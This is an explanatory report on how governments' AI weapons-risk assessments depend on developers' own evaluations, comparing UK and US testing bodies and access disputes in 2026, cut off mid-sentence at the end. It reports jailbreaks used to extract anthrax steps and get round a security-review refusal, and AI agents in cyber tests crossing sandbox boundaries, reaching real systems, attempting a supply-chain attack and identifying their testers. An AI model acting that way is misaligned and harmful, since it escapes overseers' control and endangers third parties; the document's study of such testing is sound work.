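# National AI weapons-risk assessments that rest on developers' own evaluations

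## What a national AI weapons-risk assessment is

A national AI weapons-risk assessment, or national assessment, is a government's published or filed finding on how much AI models help people make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The finding may be a single sentence, such as "This model does not give novices serious help with a biological weapon."

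Several steps can separate that sentence from the test behind it. First, the company that built the model carries out a developer evaluation, a test that the company designs, runs or pays for. The company publishes the result in a system card, which reports a model's tests, safeguards and risk conclusions (some developers call it a model card). Officials then draw on the card for the national assessment. The last readers would be international reviewers, experts from outside the state who examine its assessment for an international body or agreement. Their role is still hypothetical for AI weapons risk, because no treaty in force requires states to produce these assessments or let anyone review them.

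The early part of this chain is easy to follow for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model the US company Anthropic released in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the biology passages of its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 people in that scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its capability thresholds for biology, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. thezvi agreed with the conclusion but wanted to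 know what higher number would have changed it.

Suppose a ministry now writes that Mythos 5.2 gives no serious help with biological weapons. A reviewer who has only that sentence cannot learn about the 15 working days or the 3 out of 10. Nor can the reviewer learn that the best-rated report came from a team of phage experts, which makes the exercise poor evidence about novices.

### What the finding has to establish

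A weapons-risk assessment has to establish what the model can do, and also whether its safeguards hold, who might misuse it, and what materials and skills those people would still lack.

The developer has the best evidence about the model's abilities because it has the unreleased versions, the version that does not refuse requests, and the full record of its own tests. Outsiders can get these only from the company.

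Safeguards can change an assessment's finding about the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic offers its November model in two versions. On Fable 5.2, the widely available version, classifiers (programs that screen requests) block most biology research tasks, and another model, Opus 5, answers instead. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser limits. A finding therefore has to name the version it covers. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to earlier Mythos and Fable models because of their capabilities, then lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

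Only the developer can easily see whether the filters are switched on everywhere. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. An outside test of the public product would probably have missed this.

It is mostly the state that knows who might misuse a model. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence service, announced that it had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre draws on expertise from other bodies and combines all sources of intelligence, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. McCallum put the most emphasis on bioweapons among possible misuses, but stressed that the danger was "not yet realised". He also said that fairly unsophisticated attackers could become more capable if guardrails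 do not work as intended, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

A company can see only its own users' activity, but that information still has some value. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. In a September 2026 report, the company flagged five cases of biological work with potential weapons applications, without claiming that the users meant harm, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Other misuse spreads across companies, and no single developer's records would show the whole pattern. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants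 had used tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices.

A chatbot cannot supply the materials or the practical skill needed to make a virus. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that kits for assembling and growing viruses cost a few hundred dollars online. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in the same article that putting genetic material into cells does not reliably yield a virus. Textbooks alone do not teach someone to troubleshoot a failed experiment. A government also knows what its own suppliers must check, and the same model could be more dangerous in a country where nobody screens orders. British guidance on screening orders for synthetic genetic material is voluntary, according to EconoTimes, while the US has introduced new rules on ordering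 synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

A national assessment needs what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models in Britain, calls risk modelling: mapping the path from a particular ability to actual harm. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025 under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, AISI warned that testers cannot turn results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, which often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors. So even a very good developer evaluation cannot establish weapons risk by itself. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a preprint on the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

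### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the quickest evaluations to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the US non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. According to figures compiled by Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61%. These results come from separate studies, possibly with different models, but the gap between 28% and 55% suggests that novices do not make full use of a model's abilities. To test cyberattack skills, AISI uses practical exercises in which a model has to find a hidden "flag" on a target computer system.

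In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model themselves. AISI's experts either follow a scenario's set steps or start from a broad goal and explore. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot, told the New York Times that the chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask (reported in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). This testing covers a narrow range of scenarios in depth, and experts usually try each one only once.

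Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have, such as internet search. An uplift trial measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In February 2026, the non-profit Active Site published the first randomised uplift trial in a working biology laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with minimal biology experience tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet, according to Hindustan Times. The researchers found no significant uplift, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

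In a safeguard test, testers try to get past a model's refusals and filters, for instance with known prompt tricks. This is called jailbreaking. A good result is evidence that the safeguards work, but the model's underlying ability may still be dangerous if somebody later finds a way past them or obtains a version without them.

A tester's choice among these methods often depends on the time available. AISI planned to finish and report automated tests within one to two weeks. It planned to keep full red-teaming and uplift trials, which can take several weeks, for models that had already raised concerns. It cautioned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

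### Four uses of a company's result

A state can repeat a developer's result, examine the data behind it, run the test again, or replace it with a test from elsewhere.

- A restated result is a developer's result that the national assessment repeats without checking. A ministry would be restating if it wrote, on the strength of Anthropic's system card alone, that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2.
- A re-analysed result is one whose underlying data and method the state has examined. The nearest public example did not involve a state. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts from Active Site's trial on behalf of SecureBio and the think-tank RAND. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Where a mid-2025 model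 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, a 2026 model recommended the right ones. A state that had merely repeated the trial's headline would not know that it was going out of date.
- A re-run result comes from a developer's test that the state or its contractor has carried out again. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, a figure that Help Net Security repeats. A government agency with the same list, the same scoring and access to the model could check it.
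- An independent test is one that a body outside the developer's control designs and runs, with its own access to the model. AISI built one with SecureBio, which it describes in the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The test measures whether AI agents can reconstruct specialised biology software from limited public information. If they can, a developer gains less protection by keeping such software closed.

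The order is only a rough guide to strength, because a re-run repeats any flaws in the original design, which a careful re-analysis might have caught. Each label applies to a single claim rather than a whole document. For example, Help Net Security reports that AISI and two other outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, so an assessment of that model could combine Anthropic's figures with those from the outside testers.

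Some states will also read the findings of another state's testers. AISI, for example, shares its findings with allied governments. An ally that repeats them relies on AISI rather than the developer, but it has not checked anything itself.

### Why states depend on developers

Testing takes staff and equipment. AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world but still considered uplift trials too slow and demanding to cover every area of concern. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute in October 2026. A state with no such body has only the system card and perhaps a few specialists who can read it critically.

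By AISI's standards, a high-quality independent evaluation needs a good deal of help from the developer, since money does not buy access to the model. AISI wanted a version trained to be helpful without refusing, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. It also wanted regular talks with the company's technical staff, including about the company's internal results, which it would use for calibration.

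The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will also work with models that companies supply, although its purpose is to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments, not to test models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts government funding and company commitments at up to £300 million in total. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, £200 million of this is credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models.

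Companies withhold commercial and dangerous details, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. Governments also keep their intelligence and test questions secret. AISI used code names for companies and testing exercises, gave access only to named staff, and looked for ways to assure companies of its results without revealing its full method. Officials may therefore have better evidence than they can publish, and the public assessment may rely on company figures even where the government has done its own work.

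### The absence of a binding review system

As of December 2026, no treaty in force requires a state to assess how AI models contribute to weapons, to file such an assessment, or to submit it to international review. Some domestic laws require developers to report to a regulator, but those duties apply to companies rather than states.

The United States and China have moved furthest towards regular talks. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, in parallel statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before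 release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would not require either government to share its findings.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require both governments to have domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. After President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same article quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

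The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026, before a governmental dialogue in Geneva. Its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*. The panel assesses scientific evidence for all governments, but it does not examine states' filings about the models their companies build. The Biological Weapons Convention bars its members from making, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using biological weapons, and a working group on strengthening it is scheduled to meet in Geneva on 7–11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. The ban applies regardless of how a weapon's makers learned to build it, but the convention does not require members to report on AI models.

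## Which governments can test advanced models themselves

To test a model for weapons risks itself, a government needs specialists who can design the test, a secure place to run it and a company willing to supply the model. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack even the specialists, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel called the institutions that could assess models independently "embryonic". Expertise has developed where the companies are based. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and firms in these two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models.

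If the panel is right, most national assessments would have to start from tests run by someone else. Britain and the United States are the clearest exceptions.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to a 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express. The staff include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was previously a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI still finds it hard to hire people. It pays at most £145,000 a year below senior level, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

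In one session that the article describes, four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until the chatbot gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. This safeguard test showed that a skilled team could get past the model's refusals, but it did not show that a novice could use the instructions to make a weapon.

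The AI Security Institute (AISI) was reporting on chemical and biological tests as early as May 2024, according to its list of publications. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The New York Times lists AISI's main subjects as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. That list does not include nuclear weapons, so a British national assessment that covered them might combine government tests on some weapons with company tests on others.

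AISI can do some of its work without any company's permission. In October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and run. The study examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes these models safer, and found that further training might undo the protection. Any state with the right specialists could run such tests. For closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, a government depends on what the developer agrees to provide.

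Even AISI has no regulatory power, and the New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

Ministers have been reluctant to say which models AISI tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in a written parliamentary answer that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. International reviewers could easily get the same answer. If the British government said that a model posed little risk, reviewers might have no public way to find out whether AISI had ever received it.

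### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that companies had not yet released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, the kind of access AISI wants for its own tests.

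The New York Times puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million for 2026. This is hard to compare with AISI's £360 million, which does not appear to be a figure for one year. CAISI can also bring in evaluators from across the US government for its tests, and it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies.

CAISI's agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings. Evaluators there could compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of how weapons work, which a company cannot normally do alone. But NIST did not say whether any of the 40 evaluations took place in such a setting, or how many concerned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The total is therefore good evidence that CAISI gets access to models, but weaker evidence about weapons testing.

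The May announcement added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and a spokesperson said those partnerships continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The article also states that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job.

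Outsiders know little about the standards that American evaluators apply, so a reviewer could know that CAISI had tested a model without knowing what counted as passing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use under the new agreements. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations from both left and right asked the Trump administration in September 2026 to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public.

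### The EU AI Office and the other institutes

The European Union has a legal power to test AI models that Britain lacks. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Even with access, testers still need to know which questions to ask the model about pathogens or nerve agents.

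Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to AISI, according to the New York Times, and South Korea has one too. Australia's is among the newest. It opened in 2026, the year after Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders there. That May, the two institutes agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings.

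AISI's publications list records other links. In 2024, AISI announced a partnership with the Canadian institute and a collaboration with Inria, France's national institute for digital research. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026, and an international network of testing institutes met in Seoul the following month to work on common methods. These links help institutes learn from each other, but joining a network or signing a research agreement does not show that an institute has tested any model for weapons risk. Reviewers would need to ask each institute which models it has tested, for which weapons, and with what access.

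Governments with little testing capacity may prefer to borrow another country's. In April 2026, after AISI tested Anthropic's first Mythos model, Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. In late November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further, saying he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

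This could give many states a better source than a developer's system card. But if an American company or the US government withheld a model from AISI, every country that relied on AISI would also go without a test of that model.

### The 2026 dispute over access

In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that had received Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

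In June, the US government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls applied to foreign users, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, days after their release, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

A third party's research paper had triggered the decision. According to Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to assess the paper, the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused to do. She said they then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that these were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not block them without making the models worse at fixing bugs. She believed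 she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

Forty-two security executives and researchers signed an open letter against the controls, saying that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities. The US government may have had further evidence, but outsiders could not check the paper, and the decision cut off users in every country. To end the controls, Anthropic later tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

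British politicians drew different lessons from this. In a parliamentary exchange in June, a minister said that AISI had early access to models because developers respected it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that without a realistic plan the UK could lose access "at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

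On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let AISI test the model before release, though it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro said this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

There is good evidence that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, so AISI had not been singled out. In a statement to journalists, the Cabinet Office did not dispute the Financial Times report, but said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Asked about the report in the Commons, Burnham spoke about AI's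 risks and benefits in general, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

The reason for the exclusion is much less certain. Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but this came from an unnamed government source and was unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment, though it had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. That statement confirms that the US government had some part in deciding who got access, but not that it asked Anthropic to leave AISI out.

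On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico soon reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed the report and asked both companies to confirm it, but had no reply by publication.

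A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The claim is compatible with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers went first, in which case the policy would delay AISI's tests but not prevent them. If the delay lasted past a model's release, AISI would lose the chance to get problems fixed beforehand.

AISI had access again from October, when Narayan said on the record that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models after its talks with the US, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

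AISI had regained access to Anthropic's models by November, since it was among the outside organisations that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). He was answering a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, but did not say whether AISI had tested that model.

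There is therefore public evidence of a gap in Britain's access to one model, and probably of a delay for others, but not of a general loss of access to American models. The timing matters to international reviewers because an assessment written in September could have rested on company data, while one written in November rested on AISI's own tests. An assessment should include when the government had the model and which version it had.

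### What voluntary agreements leave out

AISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. In November 2026 a Commons committee concluded that these do not guarantee that AISI will see models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten critical gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of safety claims.

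The House of Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had also praised AISI's technical skill but called for a regulator that could compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

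Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. One argument for the system is that AISI has received unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and companies have worked with it to fix the problems it found. A company that hands over a model only because the law requires it might offer less technical help, and AISI has said good evaluations need a lot of it.

A British law would also have limited reach. The committee noted that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government told a company to hold the model back, the company would probably delay its British launch, and AISI still would not have the model. A legal power would help more where a company was reluctant but its own government had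 no objection.

### The incident in AISI's cyber tests

The most useful version of a model for testing is also the most dangerous one to run. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests in which AI agents, powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unsanctioned actions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the agents crossed the test's boundaries and reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm, but its summary describes sustained action directed at real people and organisations.

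The risks came from internet access, software tools, login credentials and reduced safeguards. A tester cannot remove all of these, because an agent with no tools cannot show what it could do in a real attack, and one with full safeguards may refuse to try. AISI already had some warning that containment was difficult. In April it had put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of the people running it and a timeline of some of its research.

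On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Later that month it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). An institute has good reason to hold back its riskiest cyber tests while it rebuilds its test environment. A national assessment written during that time would have to rely more on the developer's figures, even in a country with a strong institute.

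Anthropic has had this problem too, and has admitted that its agents escaped test environments and breached outside organisations. But after the incident, governments that are only starting to build capacity have a higher standard to meet. A new institute could hire excellent biologists and security researchers and still not be ready to run a model without safeguards.

### Company money in the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

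The new AI Biosecurity Lab also raises the question of whether the British government can judge companies impartially while it depends on them for other work. OpenAI and Anthropic could contribute up to twice as much to the lab as the government's £100 million, according to the Hindustan Times. Google DeepMind will also work closely with the lab and seek to provide access to its models.

The government's case is based on the lab's purpose, which is meant to include stopping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon as well as speeding up medical research. Researchers need powerful models for this work, and the companies that own those models can supply them. The companies' contribution also spares taxpayers some of the cost of computing. And since the lab's main job is not to evaluate the companies' products, the companies are not directly paying for its judgment of them.

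But the same government also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through AISI, and might later report on them to other states. Officials could hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a company that was supporting a flagship national project. The companies' support adds to this worry because it includes credits for their own models, so the lab's scientists may build their work around products that would be hard to replace. The lab's work on preventing misuse is also close to AISI's work on biological weapons, so the two bodies may share staff or advice.

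There is no evidence that the money has changed any AISI finding. AISI has dealt with a conflict of interest before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. A government that wants to keep its lab running cannot give up the companies' support as easily as an individual can sell shares. It could publish the terms of the commitments, including whether a company can withdraw its commitment, and keep the lab's staff out of decisions about AISI's test results. International reviewers would then not have to rely only on the government's assurance that its testers are independent.

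## What published official reports rest on

Even a government that can test models may publish findings that rest on company figures. One way to check is to trace each main weapons claim in an official report to its source and see who ran the test.

AISI and CAISI, which have their own testers, base their public findings mainly on tests they ran themselves, so their reports don't support the idea that national findings largely restate developers' results. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence but does not test models, relied heavily on Anthropic for its findings on cyberattacks. A government without its own testers is more like the panel than AISI, but few such governments appear to have published weapons findings whose sources outsiders can trace.

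### AISI's weapons findings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems. The report's passages on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks rest mainly on the institute's own tests. The institute also used outside data in places, for example to estimate how far freely available models lag behind closed ones.

For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each. People with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook these experts on biology in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher. In cyber security, the best models completed half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks.

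AISI designed and ran these tests, so they are independent, but developers still had some influence over them. Developers gave AISI access to the models, sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. AISI often could not train the models further, and it warned that its results might understate what the models can do. It also assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds, so a British finding that a model falls below a threshold could combine a government test with a limit the company chose.

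AISI does not name the models or companies in its report's results, and it withholds details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. A ministry could therefore cite the report to show that models in general have become better at biology, but not to support a statement about one product.

The AI Security Institute's October 2026 biology work is easier to trace. The Institute published a paper describing how it tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biology software. Its study of protein models used open-weight models, which other researchers can obtain.

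### One biology claim traced to its source

AISI's most striking biology finding comes from a study in which non-experts tried to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for viral recovery, which means producing infectious virus from genetic material. Some had AI models and others had only the internet.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* went further than AISI did, both in reporting that AI made a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol and in saying that AISI had tested this in a real laboratory.

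AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model as with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the change in the success rate depends on how many people succeed with only the internet. If 10% did, their odds would be 0.10 divided by 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.52, which is a success rate of 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 40% succeeded with only the internet, the rate with a model would be 76%, which is less than double.

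AISI did not publish either group's success rate. The description "almost five times more likely" is accurate only if very few people succeeded without a model.

The laboratory test was also narrower than Transformer's summary suggests. AISI used other AI models to score AI-generated protocols from 1 to 10, and treated any score below 5 as a sign that an essential component was missing. It then tried some protocols in a laboratory to check the scores, but did not say that these included the protocols the non-experts wrote.

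The published evidence goes back no further than AISI's own study. AISI did not give the number of participants, the models they used or the exact instructions. As a rough estimate of the study's size, the confidence interval would fit a few hundred protocols in total, if it is a standard 95% interval for two equal groups and between 10% and 50% of the internet group succeeded. One person may have written several of them.

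The first source is a government test, with no sign that it relies on a company's result. But an allied government that used the 4.7 figure would have to ask AISI for the data to re-analyse the result.

It would also have to be careful about what the figure means, since carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant uplift on the full set of core tasks, although the novices with AI did better on 16 of 17 measures, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

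AISI's internal studies also provide some evidence on practical work. Novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This could mean that the advice helped, or that the most motivated participants asked more questions.

One ministry could cite AISI's protocol study as evidence that AI gives novices serious help, while another could cite Active Site's main result as evidence that it does not. Both citations would be accurate, but reviewers who read only one would not learn from it that the other study existed.

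Findings also go out of date as others repeat them. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported MI5's warning about biological weapons alongside an AISI finding that models still struggled to design plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. The finding matches one in AISI's December 2025 report, which covered models released up to October 2025. A government that repeated the finding from the article could easily present a weakness in year-old models as current.

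### American government tests

CAISI's public work on Chinese models also rests on its own tests. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alongside four American models. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the company's models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The headline findings covered performance, cost, security and censorship, but not biological weapons.

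CAISI was independent of DeepSeek but not neutral, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and was comparing a foreign competitor with American companies. Reviewers from a third country might reasonably want to repeat the tests. They could run the DeepSeek models on the public benchmarks, but not on the ones CAISI kept private.

Another part of the US government, Los Alamos National Laboratory, has attempted the more difficult kind of biology study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which the laboratory's researchers tried to measure how much AI improved the practical skills of employees with no earlier experience of hands-on biology experiments. The researchers warned that such studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run. Because this study was a pilot, a government could treat its results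 only as early evidence.

### Governments that do not test models

Britain and the United States have their own testers, so their reports cannot show what a government without testers would write. Few governments without testers appear to have published a finding on AI and weapons and cited their evidence for it, whether in threat assessments, national risk registers, or parliamentary or defence studies. This is not very surprising, since the United Nations panel reported that fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy.

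Readers may not be able to tell what evidence a published threat assessment rests on, even in Britain, which has one of the best testing bodies in the world. When the head of MI5 said in October 2026 that the danger from AI misuse was "not yet realised", he gave the public no source. His judgement could have drawn on secret intelligence, AISI's tests, company data or all of these.

The claim that national findings largely restate developers' results therefore remains untested for the countries where it is most likely to be true. The best substitute is a report by an official body that, like a ministry without testers, has to rely on other people's evidence. Two prominent international reports fit this description.

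### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is an evidence review that independent experts wrote for governments under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel. One of its main points about biological weapons is that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

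This claim is explicitly based on company evidence. It would be true even if the companies' tests were poor, because it states only that the companies could not rule out the risk and added safeguards. A ministry could misleadingly shorten it to "AI can help novices make biological weapons", which omits the companies and turns their uncertainty into a finding.

The UN panel wrote that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods for testing safety, and that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. It relied on Bengio's 2026 International AI Safety Report for this point, one of its most important, so the two reports do not confirm it independently. The panel's reference list has two separate entries for the 2026 report and one for an update from the same series, which a reader counting references could mistake for three separate sources.

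### The UN panel's weapons evidence

The panel's most detailed passage on cyberattacks is about Anthropic's Mythos model. For the overall effort to find software flaws with such models, the panel cites Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. It then lists some results:

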